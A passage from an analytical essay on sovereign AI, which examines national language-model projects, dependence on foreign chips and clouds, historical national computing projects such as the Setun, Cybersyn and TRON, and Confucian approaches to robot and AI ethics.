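| Learning method | Standard, with changes for efficiency and against copying | Inherited from Nvidia | Standard | No different method required |
| Hardware and suppliers | Public supercomputer in Switzerland | Nvidia chips | Data centres in India, with Nvidia's technical support | Chips provided with government help |
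| Ownership and purpose | Public universities, general use | Public funding, regional use | Private company with state support | Private companies with state support |

The cases differ most in who controls the model and what text it was trained on, and least in the learning method, because the builders' goals don't require a new one. Improving a model's Burmese takes more Burmese text and a better tokenizer, and confidentiality requires a model that runs on local machines. South Korea's target even encourages its teams to use existing methods, since copying the leaders is the quickest way to reach 95% of their performance.

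Apertus comes closest to meeting one of the conditions suggested earlier for recognizing another cosmotechnics, a record of what its makers gave up and why. The developers measured how much performance they lost by filtering out unsuitably licensed data, and accepted the loss for the sake of responsible development. But they said they did this to protect the rights of authors and website owners. European law protects those rights for any model on the market, so a French or German team could make the same sacrifice without any particular view of Swiss culture.

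## Whose chips and clouds do sovereign AI projects depend on?

The Swiss team trained Apertus on a public supercomputer, but its chips came from Nvidia, an American company. Most sovereign AI projects are in a similar position. A country can choose a model's data, weights and rules and still rely on equipment that only a few foreign companies make. How much this matters depends on what those companies and their governments can do to their customers.

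### From the data centre to the lithography machine

If the company behind the Korean chatbot needs computing power to fine-tune its model, it probably pays a cloud operator for time in a data centre, a building full of servers with its own power supply and cooling. The best-known operators, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all American. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports.

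AI calculations run on accelerators, chips that perform many multiplications at once. Nvidia designs most of them. *The Compute Hierarchy*, from the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS Research & Advisory, puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics processors, the most common type of accelerator, at about 88%. Some large customers now design their own chips. According to Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026), OpenAI is in talks to install about 300 megawatts of its Jalapeno chips in a data centre it will lease. Such chips make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, but a foreign government that rented them would still depend on an American company.

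Nvidia doesn't manufacture its own chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them and, according to TRENDS, over 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough that they don't sit idle. In *Visions of Sovereign AI*, Brause and Mulani describe the market for this memory as a Korean duopoly, so part of the chatbot's hardware may come from its own country.

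TSMC prints circuits with lithography machines, which use light to project a pattern onto silicon. The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

d = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the manufacturing process. If k is 0.3, a deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35 prints features of about 43 nanometres. An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33 prints features of about 12 nanometres. A manufacturer with only DUV machines can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines.

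### Where the chips are and who owns them

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides sovereignty over computing power into three parts: how much computing power a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the accelerators. The study covers nine cloud providers that together have about 70% of the global market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. The providers' websites list the accelerators available to rent in each "cloud region", a cluster of large, connected data centres.

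ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had accelerators. The table combines that article's counts by location with the ownership counts in The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* and the supplier figures in Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Where are the regions with accelerators? | 26 in the United States, 22 in China, 27 in the European Union and 57 elsewhere, in 33 countries altogether |
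| Whose companies own them? | American companies 87, Chinese companies 39, European companies 6 |
| Whose companies supply the accelerators? | Only the United States and China have domestic suppliers, and American chipmakers supply over 95% of accelerators |

The European Union has more of these regions than the United States, but European companies own only six worldwide, so non-European companies must own at least 21 of the EU's 27. Of the 33 countries, 24 have hardware suitable for training, and the other nine have hardware suitable only for inference (running a finished model). Brazil is the only South American country on the list, and South Africa is the only African one.

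The census counts a region once, however many chips it contains. It also leaves out smaller local providers and public supercomputers like the Swiss one, which governments often build when they want independence. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* avoids the first problem by weighting 775 data centre projects outside the United States by investment. American companies operate projects that account for 48% of that investment. The operator's nationality matters legally because a government can give its own companies orders about equipment they run abroad. American courts, for example, can require American companies to hand over data stored in other countries.

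### National facilities with American partners

In May 2025, OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres at home and offer their citizens adapted versions of ChatGPT. Its first project was Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the wider campus as the largest of its kind outside the United States, with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42, the UAE's national AI company, leads the consortium and is building the first gigawatt with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it.

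The UAE contributes electricity, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). At full load, the first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now, and state-backed companies can build power plants for it without the long queues that developers face in the United States. Everything beyond that first gigawatt is still only planned. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026 and, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, were nearly finished in October.

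The facility is therefore the UAE's own in territory, only partly in ownership, and not at all in its accelerators. The Decoder reports that the UAE also excluded Chinese technology in exchange for products from Nvidia and Microsoft.

Hosting a data centre on home territory also carries a military risk. According to The National, Iran hit two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and the following month its military released a video identifying Stargate as a target. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) argues that such disruption makes dependence on a regional cloud a matter of service continuity as well as legal compliance. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, describes a plan to replace the single campus with smaller, hardened sites. The drawback, according to The National, is that large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

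Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments as sovereign AI. It finds that their products can increase domestic control over data, infrastructure and local models, but often change whom or what a country depends on without ending its dependence. Stargate UAE is an example of this.

### What export controls have changed

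Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it also keeps the best chipmaking equipment from Chinese manufacturers. The Biden administration went further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for access to chips and controlled model weights. The Trump administration never enforced it.

Chinese companies partly got around the chip restrictions by renting chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) connects the American response to the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of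 diverting Nvidia chips to China.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that a new US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 16,000 units each. Data centres above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. If a data centre won't identify its customers, its supplier is presumed to need a licence.

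The rule also requires licences to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to buyers with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements. An American cloud operator in Singapore can therefore import chips more easily than a Singaporean one, which gives the country a reason to rent from the American company. The rule was aimed at China but could also affect AI Singapore, which makes the SEA-LION models. AI Singapore trains on few chips, though, so it can probably rent what it needs.

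The same rule formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule and keeps the favourable terms the UAE received in July 2026. Most advanced chips still need a licence to go there, but officials review applications with a presumption of approval.

### Training on Huawei's chips

China has gone furthest in replacing American accelerators. Huawei, which has been on an American trade blacklist since 2019, makes the Ascend accelerators. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports Huawei's estimate that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, though the company gave no figures. The article also says that a single Ascend chip is weaker than Nvidia's best, partly because China's manufacturers have no EUV machines. Huawei compensates by connecting very large numbers of chips to work like one computer.

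Running a model on these chips is much easier than training one. In June 2026, a team led by Huawei claimed to have carried out post-training, the stage after pretraining, on a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights. According to the Shenzhen government, the team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five models trained on Chinese chips and reports that more laboratories are trying to move earlier training stages onto them.

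China's most ambitious laboratories haven't switched completely to domestic chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reported in September that DeepSeek and its peers still relied largely on Nvidia for training and used more domestic chips to run the finished models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models.

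Different chips can lead to different models. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* reports that researchers redesigned the architecture of Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion weights, to suit the 8,192 Ascend chips it was trained on. If more laboratories do this, American export controls may create some of the variety in network design that Lu and Van Kleek want. So far the evidence is one report from a small outlet, and the redesign was meant to make training faster.

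### Price, cut-off and terms of use

A dominant supplier can raise its prices even if it is domestic. Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components, while its Chinese customers had no direct access to Nvidia's most advanced processors.

China is also the best-documented case of a cut-off. Mint's *Huawei’s Plan to Become China’s Nvidia* quotes Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, who explained the company's strategy by saying, "We can’t be at the mercy of others forever". After a cut-off, a country can keep using chips it already owns, much like weights it has downloaded, but it can't easily replace those chips or get more. Rented chips are more vulnerable because the owner can end the service.

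Suppliers and their governments can also attach conditions. The UAE had to exclude Chinese technology, and data centres in many countries must now find out who ultimately owns their customers. Neither condition affects the values a chatbot expresses, for example about family duties. In the sources on chips and clouds, I found no documented case of a supplier requiring changes to a national model's values, so there is much less support for the fear that foreign suppliers will impose their morals than for the fear of losing access.

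### Does shared hardware rule out technodiversity?

On the strict reading, shared accelerators count against almost every project described so far, including some of China's, since its leading laboratories still train on Nvidia chips. A domestic supplier may still make the same kind of machine. According to Mint, the chairman of Huawei's supervisory board told new employees that "Huawei’s goal is to become Nvidia". If it succeeds, China will gain a great deal of independence but perhaps very little technodiversity. Hui's question about whether Huawei would only produce another Android in Chinese applies to its accelerators too.

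On the lenient reading, shared hardware need not matter, because every society uses borrowed tools. Papermaking reached Europe from China, yet nobody considers a medieval Italian merchant's account book a Chinese technology. But accelerators are much harder to copy than paper, which Italians learned to make themselves. Their supplier can also refuse to sell more, whereas nobody could take away Pao Ding's knife.

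The lenient reading therefore also requires that people can keep using the borrowed tool in their own way if the supplier objects. The families' cooperative meets this condition fairly easily, because it needs only one rented server to run a finished model and could move to another company if the first one cancelled the contract. A country that wants to train a leading model would find it harder to meet, because it needs thousands of the newest chips and few suppliers can provide them.

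### Can countries bargain over their dependence?

Defenders of interdependence argue that no country can make everything itself. CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains* considers full sovereignty infeasible for most nations, but warns that suppliers may restrict or revoke access when politics change. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* treats sovereignty as negotiating a good position within a shared system. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* prefers the term "AI agency" for a country's ability to make choices that serve its interests, and argues that countries can protect it by securing access to foreign technology and building some capacity at home.

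The UAE shows that this can work. It has energy and money that American companies need, and it has obtained chips on favourable terms. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region are discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of 20 to 30 billion dollars. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* advises Australia to offer its land and energy in a similar way. Countries without such assets, including many that general language models serve worst, have much less to offer.

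Countries that bargain also tend to get more of the existing technology. South Korea has a stronger bargaining position than most because AI accelerators need its memory chips, but its planned frontier programme will still spend most of its budget on Nvidia chips.

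## Why did earlier national computing projects converge?

South Korea's plan to spend most of its frontier budget on Nvidia chips follows an old pattern. Since the 1950s, several countries have tried to build computers, networks or software unlike the American ones, and most later adopted the same kind of technology as everyone else. The causes varied, and some now affect developers of language models too.

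### A Soviet computer that counted in threes

Almost all computers store numbers in binary, using the digits 0 and 1. The Setun, which a small team at Moscow State University built between 1956 and 1958, used balanced ternary instead. Hackaday's *The Setun Was A Ternary Computer From The USSR In 1958* (2026) explains that each digit in this system is −1, 0 or 1. The places are worth 1, 3, 9 and so on, so 5 is 9 − 3 − 1, written 1, −1, −1. Reversing the sign of every digit gives −5, so the machine needed no separate way to mark negative numbers. Dropping the last digit rounds a number to the nearest multiple of three, so 5 becomes 9 − 3 = 6.

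The team's reasons were mostly practical. *SETUN's reflections* collects the reports of American computer scientists who visited in 1958 and 1959. The Soviet engineers told them that base 3 makes the most efficient use of equipment. If the equipment needed for a digit is proportional to the number of values it can take, the equipment needed to store a large number in base b is proportional to b / ln b, which is 2.89 for base 2 and 2.73 for base 3. But the Setun stored each digit in a pair of magnetic cores and used only three of the pair's four possible states, so it lost this advantage in its memory. The visitors also heard that the machine was partly a protest against the huge, complicated computers being built elsewhere.

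*Development of ternary computers at Moscow State University*, by Brousentsov, Maslov and colleagues, reports that the Setun passed its official tests in April 1960, but industry officials were hostile to an unplanned university invention. Factories made only 10 to 15 a year, and production stopped in 1965 after 50 machines, although customers still wanted more. Its binary replacement performed no better and cost more than 2.5 times as much. The Setun team had strong reason to blame officials, but if those figures are right, cost doesn't explain why production stopped. The last model, the Setun 70, appeared in 1970, and the team later reproduced its design in software on binary computers.

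### The decision to copy IBM

By the mid-1960s, Soviet factories were making several families of computers that couldn't run one another's programs. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of large and small machines that ran the same instructions, so customers could move to a bigger one without rewriting their programs.

V. K. Levin, who led the Soviet pilot project in 1967, gives his reasons for copying IBM's design in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. Nobody in the country was seriously trying to write an operating system and the other basic software, and a compatible machine could use IBM's. IBM's documentation was also the most complete, and ordinary Soviet bookshops sold some of its manuals in translation. The government also considered French, British and German partners, but the French offered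 no workable plan, and the foreign currency for British or German licences didn't arrive in time. Levin also argues that "there was nothing specific in our country" that made its computing needs fundamentally different, which is almost exactly the assumption that Hui rejects.

Other accounts make the choice look less inevitable. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified archives to show that by 1967 the leadership knew the gap with advanced countries was growing. It concludes that the leadership ignored alternatives from leading scientists, partly because each ministry looked after its own interests. The official history dates the decision to December 1969, but Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior academician had leaked it at least five years earlier. If so, some of the later comparison of foreign models may have been a formality.

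Copying took longer than its supporters hoped. A declassified American assessment, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, put the programme at least three years behind schedule. The Soviet bloc eventually produced a working family of computers, which *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) describes as backward by Western and Japanese standards but economically and politically important.

Soviet scientists also planned a national computer network, called OGAS, to run the whole command economy. It never materialized, and the historian Benjamin Peters thinks the reasons were mainly institutional. He told CaMP Anthropology that ministries were free to resist reforms that threatened their interests, while state funding and collaboration helped the American ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. In a review of Peters's book *How Not to Network a Nation*, Yee (2017) quotes his view that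 the story has "far less to do with the technology itself" than with institutions and politics.

### Chile's Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970 and began nationalizing major industries. The state development agency, CORFO, soon had more factories than it could manage. Fernando Flores, an engineer there, asked the British consultant Stafford Beer for help in July 1971. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

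*Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes four parts of the resulting system: a network of telex machines (which send typed messages over telephone lines), software that looked for problems in factory data, an economic simulator and an operations room with screens. Engineers picked about five key measurements for each factory, such as raw materials used or the share of workers absent. When a figure went outside its normal range, the software was supposed to warn the factory's manager first, and the next level of management only if the problem lasted beyond an agreed period. Beer called the choice of this period "designing freedom", because a longer period gave a factory more independence.

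Chile's Project Cybersyn had time on only one mainframe at a time, first an IBM and then a less busy Burroughs, also American-made. Chile already had 400 unused telex machines in storage. In October 1972, when 40,000 truck drivers went on strike against the government, officials used the telex network to send about 2,000 messages a day and to direct the 200 trucks still loyal to the government. By May 1973, the system covered 26.7% of the nationalized industries to some degree. The simulator never got past the experimental stage, and the operations room remained a prototype.

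The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. According to *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012), one soldier stabbed the hand-made slides for the operations room with a knife. Officers questioned members of the team but soon lost interest, and the new government later privatized most of the firms the system had been built to manage.

### Japan's logic machines and operating system

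In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers for artificial intelligence. The project used logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules, and the machine works out what follows from them instead of carrying out a list of steps. Given the facts "Aki is Ben's parent" and "Ben is Chie's parent", and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can answer "Who is Chie's grandparent?" The engineers hoped that hundreds of processors could apply different rules at the same time, and designed special hardware and a programming language for this.

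The machines worked, but few people outside the project used them. Mass-produced general-purpose processors improved so quickly that a specialized machine soon lost its advantage, and large sets of hand-written rules proved slow to write and fragile. The ministry made the project's software freely available in 1992, and a smaller follow-up project ended a few years later.

TRON began in 1984, when Ken Sakamura of the University of Tokyo proposed a family of operating systems with open specifications that any company could implement. BTRON, the version for personal computers, had its own way of organizing documents and handling large character sets. ITRON was for the small computers inside machines and appliances. Japanese officials planned to use BTRON in schools. In 1989, the United States Trade Representative listed TRON as a trade barrier, which could have led to sanctions, and the school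 plan collapsed.

American pressure probably wasn't the only cause. NEC, the largest Japanese maker of personal computers, already sold machines that ran Microsoft's MS-DOS and had little reason to switch. ITRON, which became one of the most common systems of its kind in Japan, did much better because the appliances it controlled, such as washing machines, didn't have to run programs written for other computers.

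### France's Minitel

The Minitel was a small terminal with a screen and keyboard that connected to online services over the telephone line. A 1978 report to the French president had warned that IBM could come to control the country's information networks. The state telephone service gave terminals away from the early 1980s, at first to replace the printed telephone directory. Private companies ran most of the other services, including train bookings, banking and chat. The telephone service charged users for these on their phone bills and gave the companies a share of the money. Millions of homes had a terminal well before most French people used the internet.

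Minitel terminals received data at 1,200 bits per second, or about 120 characters a second, so a full screen of 25 lines of 40 characters took roughly eight seconds to load. This was fast enough for timetables but not for the pictures and foreign websites that the internet offered in the 1990s. Minitel was also profitable, so its operators had little reason to change it. It closed in June 2012 after about three decades.

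### Chinese characters on a Western keyboard

Chinese input is a less straightforward case. A standard keyboard has a few dozen keys, while China's 1980 character standard contains 6,763 characters. Each readable character needs a grid of at least about 16 by 16 dots, which takes 32 bytes, so a font for the whole set takes about 216 kilobytes. An English font of 95 characters on an 8-by-8 grid takes less than one kilobyte. The Apple II, a popular computer from 1977, could hold only 48 kilobytes in memory.

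In *The Chinese Typewriter* (2017) and *The Chinese Computer* (2024), the historian Thomas Mullaney describes how engineers and typists dealt with such limits. In the 1950s, typists rearranged their machines' trays to put characters that often occurred together near each other. In 1959, Samuel Caldwell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a machine on which an operator entered a character stroke by stroke. He found that the machine could usually identify the character before the operator had finished.

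Most people in China now type a word's pronunciation in Latin letters and choose from a list of candidates. Someone who types *beijing* may mean the capital, 北京, or "background", 背景. The software ranks the candidates using the surrounding words, much as a language model estimates the next token.

Keyboards and chips converged, but people still write with them in different ways. Chinese users needed a way to type Chinese that foreign products didn't provide. The methods that solved this could run on standard machines, so people could use them without giving up foreign software. Predictive typing is now common on phones everywhere, although this doesn't show that phone makers copied the Chinese methods.

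### Which causes affect language models now?

Each cause was decisive in at least one case, but there is also evidence that limits how much it explains.

| Cause | Where it mattered most | Evidence that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Software compatibility | The copying of System/360 | The Setun ended four years before the official decision to copy IBM |
| Cost at scale | The Fifth Generation project | The Setun was cheaper than its replacement |
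| Trade pressure | BTRON | NEC already preferred MS-DOS |
| Military priorities | Soviet networks | Rivalry between civilian ministries also blocked them |
| Political rupture | Cybersyn | Most managers had never adopted its central idea |

Software compatibility still favours the standard learning method and the standard chips, because most AI software is written for them. It matters less for the model itself, because a language model takes in text and returns text. The company behind the Korean chatbot could therefore replace its model without rewriting much else. The Soviet Union could not switch computers in this way, because a program written for one type would not run on another.

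Cost at scale probably matters most today. A laboratory with an unusual network design has to compete with a design that thousands of engineers improve every year, as the Fifth Generation team had to compete with ordinary processors. Freely downloadable weights make it much easier to build models with different values, languages and purposes. Soviet engineers needed years to reproduce IBM's design, whereas a small team can now download a model and adapt it in days. But a good free model also makes it harder to justify paying for a different kind of system, which discourages variety in the learning method.

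Trade pressure now mostly concerns chips, since no government can take back weights that people have already downloaded. Public purchasing is more exposed to this pressure, because a rule that reserves school contracts or research money for domestic models would resemble the BTRON plan, and trading partners might object to it in the same way.

Military priorities played a smaller part in these cases. In 1959, the Soviet officer Anatoly Kitov proposed letting civilian planners share the army's computing centres. The army refused, and he lost his post. By contrast, the American defence department paid for ARPANET and let universities use it. Military interest in AI probably encourages convergence today, because armed forces that fear a rival want at least what the rival has.

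Copies of a model's weights would survive a coup more easily than Chile's single operations room did. But the Chilean officers who had the room and its equipment could not use them without the people and purpose behind the project. Likewise, if the families' cooperative broke up, its chatbot would become an ordinary assistant again, even with the same weights.

### Did any of these projects have a different cosmotechnics?

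The Setun's designers, Brousentsov and colleagues, write that ternary logic fits nature and informal human thinking better than binary logic, and they trace its third value to Aristotle. But the engineering reasons were enough to produce the same machine. The Fifth Generation project relied on formal logic from Europe, and its best-known model, the programming language Prolog, came from Marseille. TRON and the Minitel reflected national goals, such as independence from IBM and open standards, that people could share even if they had very different ideas about the cosmos. Chinese input comes closer to the lenient reading because its users do something different with the same keyboard. However, Mullaney attributes this to the script and the limits of the machines, an explanation that doesn't require a cosmology.

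Cybersyn comes closest to what Hui calls cosmotechnics, because an account of how the world is ordered and a view of how people should live both influenced its design. Beer based the design on his "viable system model", which has five levels of control modelled on the human nervous system. He held that a cell, a worker, a firm and a nation all have this structure, much as Chinese medicine, in Hui's account, describes the body and the cosmos with the same principles. Allende insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". Medina reports in *Project Cybersyn* that Beer wanted workers to build the models of their own factories and helped to design controls for people who couldn't type. The software applied the principle of autonomy by allowing a period of grace before a warning went to higher management.

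Considerable evidence points the other way. Beer considered cybernetics a neutral science and recognized that the same tools could serve capitalists or fascists. Brazil's military government and South Africa's apartheid government asked him for similar systems, and members of Chile's opposition praised the design apart from its worker participation. Many of the project's engineers saw their work as technical. Medina describes engineers who ignored the workers and dealt directly with managers, and quotes a team member's complaint that people accepted the work only as a tool for "more effective traditional management". The head of the Chilean software team recalled that his office sent its results to CORFO without first warning the factories' managers. The hardware was American, and consultants in London wrote the first version of the software.

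The test proposed earlier is to consider what would change if a system's makers gave up their view of the world. Without Beer's and Allende's ideas, Cybersyn would have lost the period of grace and the plans for workers' models, but the telex network, the only part the government used regularly, would have been much the same. So Cybersyn satisfies the lenient reading as a design but mostly fails it in operation. The coup came less than two years after Beer's first visit, before his training programmes for workers had any effect, so we cannot know whether practice would have come to match the design.

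## Would Confucian AI ethics change the machine or only its rules?

Cybersyn took its idea of autonomy from a British theory of control. Other philosophers and engineers have started from Confucianism, whose ritual vessels are one of Hui's examples of a union between Qi and Dao, and asked how a robot or chatbot should treat people. They state their moral outlook openly, so readers can check how much of the machine changes with it.

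### Roles and harmony

Confucian role ethics is an interpretation of the classical texts by the American philosophers Roger Ames, in *Confucian Role Ethics* (2011), and Henry Rosemont, in *Against Individualism* (2015). They object that Kant and the utilitarians both begin with an abstract individual who has reason or interests before having any relationships, and they deny that such an individual exists. In their view, the woman with the job offer is her mother's daughter, her students' teacher and her neighbours' neighbour, and without any such roles there would be nobody left to have duties. What she owes her mother differs from what she owes a student, and she learns it by living in the relationship.

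Roles often conflict, and the Confucian ideal for handling this is harmony (*he*). In *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* (2014), the philosopher Li Chenyang distinguishes harmony from sameness (*tong*). The *Zuozhuan*, an early Chinese chronicle, illustrates the difference with a soup. A cook balances fish, vinegar, salt and plums, and nobody would enjoy water seasoned with more water. A minister who approves whatever the duke approves is like the added water, while a good minister points out the faults in a plan the duke likes. Li therefore treats tension as part of harmony, which people achieve by adjusting their differences to fit together. A chatbot that gave every Korean the majority's answer would produce sameness rather than harmony.

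### Liu's rules for robots

In *Confucian Robotic Ethics* (2023), the philosopher JeeLoo Liu converts Confucian virtues into rules for robots that make their own decisions. She admits that this requires a "liberal interpretation", because Confucian ethics cultivates character and doesn't consist of rules.

Her first rule, drawn from the virtue of loyalty, is that a robot "must first and foremost fulfil its assigned role". She takes loyalty to mean loyalty to the role, not to a superior. Under this rule, a care robot should not judge whether a patient's life is worth living or help with euthanasia, even at the patient's request. A self-driving car should protect its passenger, so it should not steer into a tree to avoid a school bus. A car programmed on utilitarian principles might do so because of the number of children on the bus.

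Liu supports this rule with a remark by Confucius that guarding one's office is better than guarding the Dao. In the *Zuozhuan*, the remark follows a story about a gamekeeper who ignored a duke's summons because the duke had used the signal for a different rank. So keeping to one's role can mean disobeying a ruler.

The second rule comes from reciprocity, or not imposing on others what one would not want for oneself. A robot has no wants, so Liu proposes programming it with a scale of human preferences and forbidding it to take the lowest-ranked actions when it has alternatives. Radical injustice may be ranked as worse than physical harm, and she accepts that some robots might then join a revolt. The third rule requires the robot to speak and act in a trustworthy way, which is different from never lying, because a virtuous person sometimes lies. The robot would learn this from a databank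 of how trustworthy people have behaved.

Liu describes her case as conceptual and doesn't offer an algorithm. Her design needs a role description, a preference scale and a collection of examples, and a laboratory could use all three for a Kantian robot too. She must also decide what happens when virtues conflict. In the later *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*, she asked people whether robots should lie and whom they should rescue first. If she uses the answers to rank the virtues, much of what the Confucian robot does will depend on survey data.

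A deeper objection comes from the Confucian tradition itself. In the *Analects*, Confucius complains that people think they are good children because they feed their parents. They feed their dogs and horses too, he says, and he asks what the difference is without reverence. Liu concedes that robots lack moral feelings and claims only a "functional" morality for them.

### Wong's question about practice

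Pak-Hang Wong, who has written on Confucianism and technology since 2012, pays more attention to what a technology does to the people around it. In "Rituals and Machines" (2019), he responds to the worry that automation deprives people of practice in acting morally. Confucians believe that ritual, from greetings to mourning, trains character, so Wong thinks we should ask whether a technology leaves room for ritual.

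A care robot could obey all of Liu's rules and still fail this test if it replaced the visits through which a daughter learns to be a daughter. The remedy might be to remove a function or not to use the robot at all, which is close to what the families' cooperative decided.

### Robots that object

Qin Zhu, Ruchen Wen, Tom Williams and colleagues study robots that refuse orders or rebuke the people who give them. According to Confucian texts, ministers and children should object when a ruler or parent is about to do wrong. The researchers worry that a robot may weaken people's sense of right and wrong if it handles an improper request badly. The robot can object by appealing to a general norm, such as "cheating is wrong", or to a role, such as "a good teammate wouldn't cheat".

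In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, Wen, Kim and colleagues compared the two strategies in four experiments with 316 people. Role-based language seemed to work better when people could reflect on ethical principles, and a chance to practise afterwards may have helped them grow into the role. These tentative findings don't show that role-based language is better in general.

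A related experiment led by Boyoung Kim, *Robots as Moral Advisors* (2021), gave participants a chance to earn extra money by cheating. Before they chose, a robot encouraged honesty with an argument based on duty, virtue or Confucian roles. The advice did little to reduce cheating overall, and the preliminary evidence slightly favoured the argument based on duty.

In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend* (2022), Wen, Han and Williams present a system that uses the relationship between robot and person, alongside ordinary rules, both to reason morally and to explain why the robot refuses a command. They describe it as the first computational approach to centre on relational roles. Members of the group have also argued that language modelling, which imitates existing text, is a poor basis for robots that need moral competence. Their moral outlook was at least part of the reason they preferred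 a different kind of program.

### Tan Zhi-Xuan's case against preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by the AI researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, argues that developers should align a system to the standard raters apply when they compare answers, rather than to the raters' preferences. Raters usually aren't reporting what they themselves want. When they choose the more harmless answer, they apply a standard that somebody gave them, so their choices are evidence about that standard. The right standard for a narrow tool depends on its task. For a general chatbot, it is the ideal of a good assistant, which is more limited than human morality as a whole and doesn't always match the user's wishes. The paper argues that the people affected should negotiate these standards.

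The paper also says that existing methods in effect already do this, even though engineers describe them as learning preferences. Adopting the proposal could therefore mean asking raters "Which answer would a good care assistant give?" and then fitting the same reward formula to their replies. The assistant's role also differs from a Confucian one, because people can agree on the terms of an assistant's job, while nobody negotiates what it is to be a daughter before becoming one.

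### Language models and Confucian principles

Recent work on language models tends to treat Confucianism as a label or a short list of values. *PICACO* (2025), a method for steering models with prompts, scores a "Confucian" answer on four values from a standard psychological list: benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. In one example, a general statement about treating people with compassion gets 10 for benevolence, although it mentions no social roles. *Kongzi* (2025) describes models named after Confucius but designed for historical questions. Their builders used continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Nvidia hardware, as most laboratories do.

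*C-VARC* (2025) is closer to moral training. Its makers used this collection of 257,609 Chinese rules of thumb to tune versions of Qwen and Llama. It has three dimensions and 12 core values, the same structure as the Communist Party's official list of core socialist values. That list includes harmony, but the values in *C-VARC* are not specifically Confucian.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) shows how someone could train a properly Confucian model. The researchers wrote four constitutions, based on consequentialism, Kantian ethics, Aristotle's virtues, and Aristotle's account of natural subordinates. In the kind of procedure they describe, a model criticizes an answer according to its constitution and revises it, and the revised answers become training data. None of the four constitutions was Confucian, but using one would mean replacing a document and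 rerunning the procedure, with the rest of the machine unchanged.

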